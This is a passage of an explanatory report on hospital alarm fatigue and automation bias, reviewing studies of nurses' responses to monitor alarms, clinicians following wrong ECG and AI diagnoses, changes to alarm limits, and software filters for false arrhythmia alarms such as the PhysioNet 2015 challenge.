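Observers who record how nurses respond to alarms must also decide what counts as a good response. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* classed 61.1% of responses in intensive care as "ineffective" before a training programme, a category that includes ignoring an alarm, responding late, and silencing or deactivating it without investigating the cause. Poor responses were therefore common on these units, but the percentage doesn't show that earlier false alarms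 caused them.

A more direct test would randomly assign some wards to a system with fewer false alarms and time staff responses to simulated emergencies on all the wards. Simulation would help because real emergencies are rare. The pilot project *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* changed the monitors' settings in one intensive care unit, but it measured alarm rates and nurses' attitudes, not response times.

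### When a slow response is reasonable

Suppose a baby keeps kicking off an oxygen sensor. The nurse has just replaced it and seen that the baby is pink and breathing normally, and a parent is beside the cot. When the oxygen alarm sounds again two minutes later, the nurse finishes giving another child medication before going back. This would count as a slow response in the video studies, but it may be the safest choice.

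Many alarms also stop before anyone could reach the bed. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A short alarm isn't necessarily false, since a baby's oxygen can drop briefly and recover, but a nurse who waited half a minute would usually find the alarm had stopped.

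Waiting is harder to justify when the nurse does not know what set off the alarm. At the children's hospital in the 2015 study, most alarms about a patient's condition also sent a text message to the nurse's phone. The message gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse in another room who relied on it could not tell whether a sensor had slipped or the patient's heart had stopped.

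A nurse's knowledge of a patient also goes out of date. The man at Massachusetts General had been walking and talking that morning, so his nurses had good reason to think he was well. After repeated alarms, nurses may be tempted to stop checking altogether. One of the intensive care nurses interviewed in 2025 said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there several days, they would just silence it. Another described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. Nobody noticed in time because the blood pressure alarm had been silenced. The patient survived but did not recover as well as hoped.

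Responding slowly to technical alarms is especially risky because the monitor may be unable to detect what happens next. In January 2009, the cables came loose from a patient in intensive care at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston, and the monitor beeped repeatedly at a low pitch. The nurses later said they had not heard it, and by the time they discovered that the patient had stopped breathing, it was too late. State investigators cited alarm fatigue and found that staff had no "sense of urgency" about low- and mid-level alarms.

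## Do clinicians follow the software when it is wrong?

Doctors can accept a wrong diagnosis that software prints on an ECG because most of its diagnoses are right, whereas nurses may learn to ignore a monitor whose alarms are usually false. In experiments, wrong software diagnoses led some doctors to make errors they would otherwise have avoided, and the effect was usually largest among less experienced readers. Correct diagnoses made doctors more accurate, so software can reduce the total number of errors while causing some new ones.

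### Errors of commission and omission

Clinicians who rely on the software can make errors of commission, as when a doctor prescribes an anticoagulant because the machine printed "atrial fibrillation" for a normal rhythm, or errors of omission, as when a nurse assumes a patient is well because the monitor missed an arrhythmia and did not sound an alarm.

A printed ECG can lead clinicians to accept a false finding and overlook a real one at the same time, because the machine prints something for every patient. The Japanese check-up service that told a man with atrial fibrillation to come back in a year had accepted the software's false finding of sinus arrhythmia and overlooked the atrial fibrillation, which the software had not mentioned.

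According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people make both kinds of error in aviation and other monitoring tasks. The ECG experiments mostly test what happens when the printout is wrong, so they provide far less evidence of how much nurses rely on a silent monitor.

### Residents who agreed with the computer's mistakes

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, had internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. The residents agreed with a wrong interpretation 67.7% of the time when they could see it, and made the same mistake 34.6% of the time when they couldn't.

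Their accuracy fell much less, from 56.7% to 48.3%, and the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Both results can be true because many residents would have been wrong anyway, and the printout changed which mistake they made. The table uses invented numbers for 100 readings to show how this could happen.

| Resident's answer | Without the computer's diagnosis | With a wrong diagnosis |
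|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Same mistake as the computer | 20 | 45 |
| A different mistake | 30 | 10 |

Clinicians here agree with the computer's wrong answer more than twice as often, but only five of the 25 extra agreements replace a correct answer, while the other 20 replace a different wrong one.

The scoring probably matters too. The figures of 67.7% and 48.3% add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same set of answers if no answer could be both correct and in agreement with the computer. An ECG often has several findings, so a resident could identify some correctly while agreeing with the computer about a false one.

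The experiment does not rule out harm from wrong printouts. A fall of eight percentage points would matter if it were real, and the study was too small to measure it precisely. A wrong printout can also do harm by replacing one mistake with another. A resident who might have written "irregular rhythm, cause unclear" and asked a cardiologist may instead write "atrial fibrillation" and start treatment.

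### A printout can change the treatment without changing the reading

Southern and Arnsten (2009) tested treatment decisions directly in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a short case history, read one ECG and chose how to manage the patient. Each took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, and the others had no computer reading.

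The false reading did not significantly affect how the residents interpreted the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the other residents. The blog post *Article review* (2010) reports that the patient actually had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and that her cardiac catheterisation was normal.

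The printout may have made residents more certain of a diagnosis they were already considering. Among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those with the false reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it. A study that recorded only the residents' interpretations would have missed this effect.

These results all come from a single ECG, and pericarditis is easily confused with a heart attack because both can raise the ST segment. The effect could be much larger or smaller for other false diagnoses, such as atrial flutter. Still, the results suggest that asking doctors to write down their own interpretation is not enough to keep a wrong printout from influencing their treatment decisions.

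### Which readers are most affected

A larger experiment compared cardiologists in training with other doctors. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, gave 100 ECGs to 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other branches of internal medicine. The fellows read them in three phases:

- without a suggested diagnosis
- with one suggestion, which was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs
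- with four suggestions, only one of which was correct

Suggestions improved accuracy overall. When there was only one, accuracy rose if it was correct and fell substantially if it was wrong.

*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond and colleagues, 2018) analysed 9,000 readings, apparently from the same experiment (30 fellows × 100 ECGs × 3 phases). It reports that a wrong diagnosis from the software reduced accuracy by 43.20% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the other fellows. These figures could be percentage points or proportions of the original accuracy. If they are proportions, a non-cardiology fellow who would normally read 60 of 100 ECGs correctly would read only about 25 correctly when given wrong diagnoses.

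On either interpretation, the drop is much larger than the one Tsai and colleagues found. Novotny and colleagues chose their wrong diagnoses deliberately, and these may have been more convincing than the mistakes real software makes.

The fellows' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and a worse one when the software's diagnosis was wrong. Bond and colleagues also tried to predict correct readings from the fellows' confidence, age, experience and job. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only 6.56% better than a guess that ignored this information. A hospital therefore could not rely on doctors' confidence to identify the readings that need a second opinion.

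Two studies of medical images examined experience in more detail. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product.

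| Experience | Brain scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 60.0% | 46.7% | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience seems to have protected readers fully on the brain scans but only partly on the mammograms. Each brain-scan percentage comes from 30 readings, so a small effect on the most experienced readers could have gone unnoticed.

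The mammogram figures exaggerate the harm of wrong suggestions because they compare them with right ones. Some of the gap is the benefit of good advice, which a radiologist working alone would not have had. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, has the same limitation because it compares wrong AI advice with error-free AI advice.

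The order of the cases may have made readers more likely to follow wrong suggestions. In the mammogram experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. *Painting the black box white* (2022), an ECG experiment with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, began with five cases the AI got right so that readers would not start out distrustful. Many hospital doctors have already seen their ECG machine make mistakes, so they may be harder to mislead.

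### When the software helps overall

Doctors also misread many ECGs on their own. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a review of 78 studies in which residents interpreted 56% of ECGs correctly, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%. Correct advice from the software can therefore help a great deal.

Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me?*, tested how accurately 23 doctors at a German university hospital read ECGs. The doctors averaged 56% accuracy with the ECG alone and 80% when an algorithm's written diagnosis accompanied it. The researchers had told them that the algorithm was very good but not perfect, though its diagnosis was in fact always correct. In many cases, therefore, the doctors did not give a fully correct answer even though they could have copied it from the page.

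Whether software helps overall depends on how often it is right. Let p be the share of its statements that are correct, g the gain in the doctor's accuracy from a correct statement, and l the loss from a wrong one. Then:

net change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × l

In the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, correct software statements raised clinicians' accuracy by 15 points, from 53.1% to 68.1%, and wrong ones lowered it by 8.4 points. The table applies these changes to software with different accuracy rates. The first three rates are those Shah and Rubin measured for sinus rhythm, all ECGs and abnormal rhythms.

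| Computer statements that are correct | Errors prevented per 100 readings | Errors added per 100 readings | Net change in correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.3 | 0.4 | +13.8 |
| 88% | 13.2 | 1.0 | +12.2 |
| 53.5% | 8.0 | 3.9 | +4.1 |
| 36% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 6.7 | −3.7 |

On these assumptions, the software helps if it is right more than about 36% of the time. Even the Polish machine that misread 39% of ECGs would add about six correct readings per 100.

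The 8.4-point loss from wrong statements is the least certain number here. If the loss were 20 points, which the results of Bond and colleagues make plausible, the software would have to be right 57% of the time to break even. It would then do slightly more harm than good on abnormal rhythms, where it was right 53.5% of the time, but it would still help on average. The gain from correct statements probably varies too. Doctors recognise most normal rhythms unaided, so their gain from a correct "sinus rhythm" is smaller than the figure used in the table.

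Counting errors also treats them all as equally serious. A hospital might accept several extra false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation to avoid one missed heart attack.

It can make sense to defer to software that is sometimes wrong. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of ECGs correctly and the software reads 88% correctly. If the doctor copied every printout, they would accept all of the software's mistakes, but their error rate would fall from 30% to 12%. They would do better still if they corrected some of those mistakes without overruling as many correct diagnoses.

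### Why an uncorrected error doesn't prove automation bias

A doctor who signs a wrong computer diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the computer. The Swedish general practitioners who left 36 false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter uncorrected may have trusted the software too much. But some would probably have misread the tracing on their own, since premature beats can make a normal rhythm look irregular to people as well.

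To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how the same reader interprets the same case without the software. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. In 93 readings with AI, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. The pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong in 81 of these cases and right in only 12.

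The AI may have caused more or fewer than 12 errors. The count could be too high because a pathologist might change their mind between two readings for reasons unrelated to the AI. It could also be too low, since some of the 81 readings may have started with a different mistake, as the residents' readings probably did in the study by Tsai and colleagues.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a stricter measure, proposed by Goddard and colleagues, which counts only cases where a person first gives the right answer and then changes it to match wrong advice. Such a change is good evidence that the advice caused the error. But the measure cannot be used when doctors see the ECG and the printout together, as they usually do, because they record no answer before seeing the advice.

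In hospital records from Cedars-Sinai, Chiu and colleagues found that doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the computer's reports, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years. This fits the experiments in which less experienced readers followed wrong advice more often, but doctors with more than 36 years' experience changed only 28.4%. The records also don't show whether the doctor or the computer was right.

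### Reading the ECG before seeing the advice

If doctors interpret an ECG before they see the computer's diagnosis, they have an answer of their own to compare it with. OwnYourAI's *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a company's summary of an experiment with 58 doctors, gives these results:

| Support | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| ECG only | 57% | 85 seconds |
| Diagnosis shown immediately | 75% | 86 seconds |
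| Diagnosis and marked ECG shown immediately | 76% | 101 seconds |
| Diagnosis shown after the doctor's own reading | 70% | 57 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marked ECG shown after the doctor's own reading | 78% | 65 seconds |

Reading first did not consistently improve or reduce accuracy. The doctors felt more competent and secure when they read first. Their shorter times are surprising because they went through two stages. The times may cover only the second stage.

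The advice in this experiment was always correct, so the results can't show whether reading first protects doctors from bad advice. In an experiment with radiologists, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers replaced 30% of the AI's outputs with plausible but wrong ones without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

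A difference of four cases could easily be chance. The two counts also measure slightly different things. Some of the 65 errors might have happened without the AI, but in each of the other 61, a radiologist replaced their own correct answer.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also recorded people's answers before and after AI advice, this time on X-ray images. Correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while wrong advice lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The students' accuracy improved by 4.4 points overall but fell by 3.4 points on images that showed disease. Average accuracy can therefore improve even as people miss more disease, which is the more dangerous error for many patients.

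### Explanations, confidence and training

An explanation might help a doctor check the software's reasoning. If the software labels a rhythm as atrial fibrillation and marks a stretch of the tracing where the doctor can clearly see P waves, the mistake is easier to spot. AuntMinnieEurope reports that explanations in the radiology experiment reduced the share of wrong advice that radiologists followed, whether the advice came first or second.

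The ECG evidence is less clear. In the study by Grundgeiger and colleagues, marking the relevant parts of the ECG increased the share of time doctors spent looking at them from 31% to 50%. Accuracy rose from 56% to 66%, but this could have been due to chance. Many of the doctors found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, so marks in the wrong place might draw attention away from the part of the tracing that shows the correct diagnosis. *Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection*, a registered experiment, is designed to compare AI predictions with and without explanations on ECGs.

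Supporting information may also make wrong advice less harmful. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI that summarised patient information in medical emergencies and, in some cases, also recommended a diagnosis. In the 408 answers clinicians gave with a recommendation, they were not significantly less accurate when it was wrong (p = 0.47). The summary may have helped them judge the recommendation, but the study could also have missed a modest drop in accuracy.

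Another approach is to display a confidence score with each diagnosis, so that doctors know which ones to check most carefully. This only works if the scores are accurate, meaning that diagnoses with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Developers can also make the software withhold its least certain predictions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but made clinicians miss more real cases. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission. A message such as "uncertain, please read this ECG carefully" might work better than no message.

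There is little evidence that training prevents these errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful AI influence. The paper recommends courses on AI and its limitations, combined with practice cases and discussion with teachers. The Pakistani trial recruited only doctors who already had AI training, so it cannot show whether training helps.

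The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. For ECGs, training could tell doctors which of the software's diagnoses are most often wrong, such as atrial flutter.

### Ignoring alarms while trusting printouts

The same clinician can have both alarm fatigue and automation bias, even though they seem to require opposite attitudes. Most of the judged alarms at UCSF were false, while most of the printed rhythm interpretations in Shah and Rubin's study were correct. A clinician who learned from experience with both devices would doubt the alarms and trust the printouts. This would be reasonable on average but lead to mistakes on the occasional true alarm or wrong printout.

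Saving effort could produce the same pattern. Suppose a doctor on a busy night shift hears a ventricular tachycardia alarm for the fifth time in an hour and silences it. She then signs an ECG that the machine has labelled "normal". She doubts one device and trusts the other, but both times she avoids stopping work to study a tracing. If effort is the main cause, telling her how accurate the devices are may help less than giving her more time.

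Even clinicians who distrust the software can be influenced by it. In the interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, most clinicians said they did not trust current ECG software, and several had learned to ignore it, but a false diagnosis could still make them uneasy. One clinician described an ECG that the machine had labelled as a STEMI and said, "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". A clinician in that position may order another test or call a cardiologist to be safe, even while believing the machine is wrong.

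A nurse who ignores a monitor's alarms can also still take the absence of an alarm to mean that the patient is safe. After dozens of false low-oxygen alarms, the nurse may stop responding to them but still assume that the monitor would sound a more urgent alarm if the patient's heart stopped. The monitor will not sound that alarm if someone has switched off the arrhythmia alarms, as happened at Massachusetts General Hospital, or if artifact has caused it to suspend its rhythm analysis.

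*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, a 2025 editorial, argues that more accurate systems may increase automation bias because people trust them more. If a hospital cut its false alarms by 90%, nurses would have better reason to respond to each alarm, but they might also check patients less often when the monitors were silent. An arrhythmia that the monitor missed could then go unnoticed for longer than it does now, when frequent alarms bring nurses to the bedside.

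## How can false alarms be cut without missing real events?

Hospitals have two main ways to reduce false alarms. Staff can change the monitor's settings so that it waits longer or allows more extreme readings before it sounds, or software can check each alarm against other signals and silence those that look false. New settings cut alarms by about two-thirds at several hospitals without an obvious rise in emergencies, but such projects are usually too small to rule out rare harm. In tests on stored recordings, filtering software silences most false alarms, but it usually silences some true ones too.

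### Limits, sounds and electrodes

The simplest change is to fit the alarm limits to the patient. Raising the upper heart rate limit from 130 to 150 would probably have prevented most of the 15,433 high heart rate alarms from the UCSF patient with persistent atrial fibrillation. But the monitor would then not sound an alarm if the rate rose from 133 to 148, so someone has to decide whether such a rise would matter for that patient.

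A hospital can also replace the sound with a silent message for rhythms that need no treatment. If UCSF had kept the manufacturer's silent message for accelerated ventricular rhythm, about a third of the alarms that the researchers judged would have been silent. Few of these alarms were true, and the true ones seem to have prompted no treatment. Silencing pause alarms would be riskier, because a long pause can be an early sign that the heart's electrical system is failing.

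Fresh electrodes and better skin preparation reduce noise and loose connections. Harvey describes a review by Paine and colleagues of eight studies that tested wider alarm limits, alarm delays, disposable ECG wires or frequent electrode changes. The reviewers considered these measures promising but unproven, because the studies were at risk of bias. New electrodes can't help when the signal is already clean, as it was for most of the false alarms at UCSF.

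More electrodes may help too. According to the website Patient Safety Solutions, failed ECG and breathing leads were the second most common source of alarms on a unit at Texas Children's Hospital. The unit switched from three leads to five and lengthened the delay before an alarm sounded. Alarms per bed per day fell by 28.5%, but the unit combined the two changes, so the figure does not show how much the extra leads contributed.

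### UCSF's lower oxygen limit

UCSF later lowered the limit for low-oxygen alarms from 92% to 88% for adult patients on two units. Wendy Horton, who runs the hospital's adult services, writes in Becker's Hospital Review that the monitors had raised an average of 58 of these alarms per patient per day at the old limit. Half ended within 30 seconds, and in 70% the reading never fell below 88%. She reports 70% fewer alarms after the change, which would leave about 17 per patient per day, and says the monitors detected falls below 88% only 11 seconds later than before.

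The 70% reduction matches the share of earlier alarms that never reached 88%, so it may be a prediction from the old data rather than a count from the two units.

The 11-second delay is presumably an average, and the actual delay depends on how fast the patient's oxygen is falling. A patient who loses one percentage point every three seconds takes 12 seconds to go from 92% to 88%, while one who loses a point an hour takes four hours. A patient who stays at 89% all night never sets off the alarm. Horton says the 70% of alarms never led to "true clinical deterioration", but the analysis she reports shows only that the reading stayed at or above 88%.

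Low oxygen alarm limits are riskier with oximeters that read too high, as some do in people with darker skin. If a device reads three points too high, an alarm limit of 88% corresponds to a true saturation of 85%.

During the pilot, UCSF tracked patient harm and calls for extra help, and staff checked charts to make sure doctors had ordered the new limit. Horton reports no patient outcomes but says the hospital is still tracking them.

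### Delays at a Stanford children's hospital

Staff at a Stanford children's hospital kept a low limit but made the monitor wait before sounding. Yang, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms*, compared alarms before and after the change in a cardiac unit and a paediatric intensive care unit. An earlier poster by the team, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (2022), gives the delays. The lower the child's oxygen, the sooner the alarm sounds:

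- 80% to 89%: after 60 seconds
- 70% to 79%: after 30 seconds
- 60% to 69%: after 15 seconds
- below 60%: immediately

Some children with heart defects normally have a saturation of 75% to 85%, so the hospital had separate settings for them.

A separate delay for each range can make the alarm late when oxygen falls quickly. Suppose a child's reading drops from 90% by one point every two seconds. It spends 20 seconds in the 80s and 20 seconds in the 70s, too short to trigger either alarm. If the timer restarts in each range, the first alarm sounds after 55 seconds, when the reading is about 62%. The poster also lists a "catchall" alarm for any reading between 60% and 89% that lasts 30 seconds. If that were switched on, it would sound at 75%.

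The hospital also set the monitor to sound for premature ventricular beats only when they reached 20 a minute. Staff in effect switched off the lower limit for breathing rate and raised the upper limit to 100 breaths a minute, but kept the apnea alarm, which sounds below three breaths a minute. The table shows the poster's figures for the average number of alarms per patient per day.

| Alarm | Cardiac unit, before | Cardiac unit, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
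|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 16.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Breathing rate | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Premature beats | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average number of alarms fell by about two-thirds in both units. The later paper reports that the median fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit, and that the reduction lasted at least two years. Part of the reduction came from removing some warnings as well as delaying others. For example, a child breathing 80 times a minute would no longer set off the breathing alarm.

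Yang and colleagues measured safety by counting rapid response calls, emergency transfers and "code" events, in which a team attempts resuscitation. None increased in either unit. Nurses reported that they could respond to alarms more easily, but families did not report better sleep.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. The first measurements were made in summer 2019 and the second in autumn 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the hospital may have had a different mix of patients.

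Counts of rare emergencies are also poor at detecting small increases in risk. Suppose a unit had 10 codes in the year before a change and 20 in the year after. Even this doubling would not be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.10), so a finding of "no increase" can't rule out a smaller rise that would still matter.

### Whether staff respond faster afterwards

Another children's hospital achieved a similar reduction. Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarises a project by Pater and colleagues in which alarm notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no change in emergency team calls or transfers to intensive care. The summary also reports that nurses were more satisfied and responded faster and more appropriately. Philips sells monitors, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

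The most relevant test of alarm fatigue is whether staff respond faster to an emergency once there are fewer alarms. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) describes a project in which Bonafide's team tested this. AHRQ reports fewer alarm notifications, fewer nurses saying they had to delay a response, and faster responses to simulated critical alarms. The project made several changes together with a hospital task force on monitoring, so fewer alarms may not be the only reason for the faster responses.

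### Checking one signal against another

Changing a monitor's settings can reduce the number of alarms, but it doesn't show which ones are false. Software can help do that by comparing the ECG leads with one another and with other signals. For example, if every lead is flat but the arterial pressure wave still shows 75 regular pulses a minute, the electrodes have probably come loose.

*Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), the web page of a competition for software that does this, describes a simple program that checks alarms against the patient's pulse. The program first checks whether the blood pressure wave is clean enough to use. If there is no pressure sensor, it uses the pulse wave from the oximeter. It then calculates the heart rate from the pulses and silences the alarm if that rate contradicts it. For example, an alarm for a heart rate above 140 is probably false if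 the pulse wave shows a rate of 90.

This check works much less well for ventricular tachycardia. The heart often keeps pumping during this arrhythmia, so a pulse does not prove that the alarm is false. A run of six ventricular beats may last only three seconds, so it hardly changes a heart rate averaged over a longer period. The competition's organisers call their simple program "particularly unsuitable" for ventricular tachycardia and ventricular fibrillation.

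Results from the MIMIC II database show the same weakness. According to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, the pressure check developed by Aboukhalil and colleagues silenced 59.7% of false alarms. It silenced no true alarms except those for ventricular tachycardia, of which it silenced 9.4%. If these rates applied to all 5,386 alarms in that study, the share of alarms that were false would fall from 43% to about 24%, but the check would also silence about 95 true ventricular tachycardia alarms.

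UCSF researchers later built a more elaborate check for ventricular tachycardia. It uses all the available ECG leads, looks for P waves, tries to recognise bundle branch block and pacing, and checks whether blood pressure or oxygen drops at the same time. In *Ventricular tachycardia and in hospital mortality* (2023), Prasad, Isaksen and colleagues tested it on stored recordings from 5,679 intensive care patients. Harvey reports that the existing monitors had detected ventricular tachycardia in 30% of the patients and the new software in 14.3%. Experts reviewed the new software's detections and confirmed the arrhythmia in 11.6% of all patients, or about four in five of those it had flagged.

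After adjustment for other factors, patients flagged by the new software were 38% more likely to die within 30 days, while an alert from the old monitors was not associated with a significantly higher risk. This suggests that the new software is better at identifying seriously ill patients. But the experts reviewed only what the new software detected, so the study does not show how many real episodes it missed.

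### The PhysioNet 2015 challenge

In 2015, PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for researchers, ran an open competition to build the best false alarm filter. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the data and results. The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, with monitors from three manufacturers. The alarms were for asystole, a very slow or very fast heart rate, ventricular tachycardia, and ventricular fibrillation or flutter. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organisers included it only if at least two-thirds of the reviewers agreed whether it was true or false.

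The organisers gave entrants 750 alarms to develop their software and kept the other 500 secret for the test. Each recording had two ECG leads, usually with a pulse or blood pressure wave, and covered the five minutes before the alarm. In a second event, the software could also use the 30 seconds after it.

The organisers scored each filter with this formula:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

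TP is the number of true alarms the filter keeps, TN the number of false alarms it silences, FP the number of false alarms it keeps, and FN the number of true alarms it silences. The score is the percentage of correct decisions, except that each silenced true alarm counts as five mistakes.

The next table shows some of the results for the 38 teams and the organisers' own software.

| Filter | True alarms kept | False alarms silenced | Score |
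|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' simple pulse check | 86% | 38% | 45.07 |
| Plešinger and colleagues, winners in real time | 92% | 88% | 81.39 |
| Fallet and colleagues, in real time | 94% | 77% | 76.11 |
| Fallet and colleagues, with 30 more seconds | 99% | 80% | 85.04 |
| Vote of the 13 best entries, in real time | 94% | 90% | 84.26 |

The winning real-time entry silenced about 13 of the 157 true alarms in the test. The vote scored higher than any single entry, but the organisers chose the number of voters after seeing the test results, so its score is probably too high. A different team came first for each type of alarm, and the best teams found ventricular tachycardia the hardest.

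Fallet and colleagues' filter kept more true alarms when it waited 30 seconds, with a reported rate of 99%. That test used only half of the test recordings, so the filter probably silenced about one of roughly 80 true alarms.

The wait also exceeds the limit in the US standard that the organisers cite, which requires a monitor to sound within ten seconds of the start of an arrhythmia. Clifford and colleagues suggest reconsidering that rule but admit that a longer delay is debatable. It would be easier to defend for ventricular tachycardia, which often stops by itself within 30 seconds, than for ventricular fibrillation, where the patient needs a shock as soon as possible.

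### What the score rewards

Suppose two filters each receive 100 alarms, of which 40 are true and 60 are false.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms kept (TP) | 38 | 40 |
| True alarms silenced (FN) | 2 | 0 |
| False alarms silenced (TN) | 48 | 36 |
| False alarms kept (FP) | 12 | 24 |
| Score | 100 × 86 / (86 + 12 + 10) = 79.6 | 100 × 76 / (76 + 24) = 76.0 |

Filter A ranks above filter B, although it silences two real emergencies and filter B silences none. Hu writes that a filter must not miss any true alarm, and a hospital that agrees would choose filter B.

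The result depends on the penalty of five, which is a judgement about how bad it is to suppress a true alarm. The two filters would tie at a penalty of about 7.6, and at eight, filter A would score 75.4 and rank below the other filter.

If filter B silenced one true alarm, its score would drop to 72.1. Silencing four more false alarms would bring the score back to almost exactly 76, and silencing a fifth would raise it above 76. At this point on the scale, then, one missed emergency counts in the formula about as much as four unnecessary alarms.

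That may be reasonable for a short run of ventricular tachycardia that needs no treatment, but it is hard to justify for asystole, and the formula gives both the same weight. The formula also does not account for quieter wards, which could help staff respond to the alarms that remain. If silencing 48 false alarms instead of 36 made nurses respond much faster, filter A might be safer in practice than it looks, but the competition could not measure this effect.

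The penalty lowers the score of a model that silences many true alarms, even if most of its decisions are correct. Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, trained a neural network on 498 of the competition's recordings, and 76.5% of its decisions were correct. But the network silenced 65 of the 158 true alarms, so its challenge score was only about 50. It was also more than 80% confident in 85 of its 117 mistakes, so silencing alarms only when the network was confident would still have let many errors through.

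Ramachandran also found that a second ECG lead helped the network much more than the pulse and breathing signals did. With one lead, the network had an AUROC of 0.706 (0.5 would be guessing). A second lead raised it to 0.783. Adding the pulse and breathing signals raised it only to 0.791, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### A larger test for ventricular tachycardia

The 2015 test set contained only 221 alarms for ventricular tachycardia. The same research group later built a much larger collection for this arrhythmia, which Lehman, Moody and colleagues (2026) describe in *VTaC*. It contains 5,037 alarms, 28.6% of them true, from three American hospitals and three makes of monitor. The group took no more than five alarms from any patient record, so one unusual patient could not dominate the results the way one did at UCSF.

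Two expert reviewers gave conflicting answers for 1,208 of the 5,742 alarms they examined (21%). The group settled most of these cases but dropped 392. It also left out alarms that the experts considered unreadable or uncertain, bringing the total excluded from the final collection to 705 (12%). These alarms are probably among the hardest to judge, and a filter on a real ward would have to deal with them too.

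In September 2026, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, reported a score of 85.08 on this collection, compared with 80.08 for the best earlier real-time filter they list. Their neural network sees only the ten seconds before the alarm. During training, it also has to predict the patient's blood pressure wave through a simple physical model called a Windkessel. This treats the arteries as an elastic tank that fills with each heartbeat and drains through the small blood vessels:

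C × dP/dt = Q − P / R

P is the pressure in the tank, Q is the flow of blood from the heart, C is the elasticity of the arteries and R is the resistance of the small vessels. The full model adds a second resistance where the blood enters.

The network estimates six quantities, such as the heart rate and the two resistances, and the physical model turns them into a pressure wave. Training penalises the network if this wave differs from the measured one. This should help because toothbrushing can make an ECG look like ventricular tachycardia, but it does not change blood pressure the way the arrhythmia would. After training, the researchers remove the physical model, so the filter can also work on patients without a pressure sensor.

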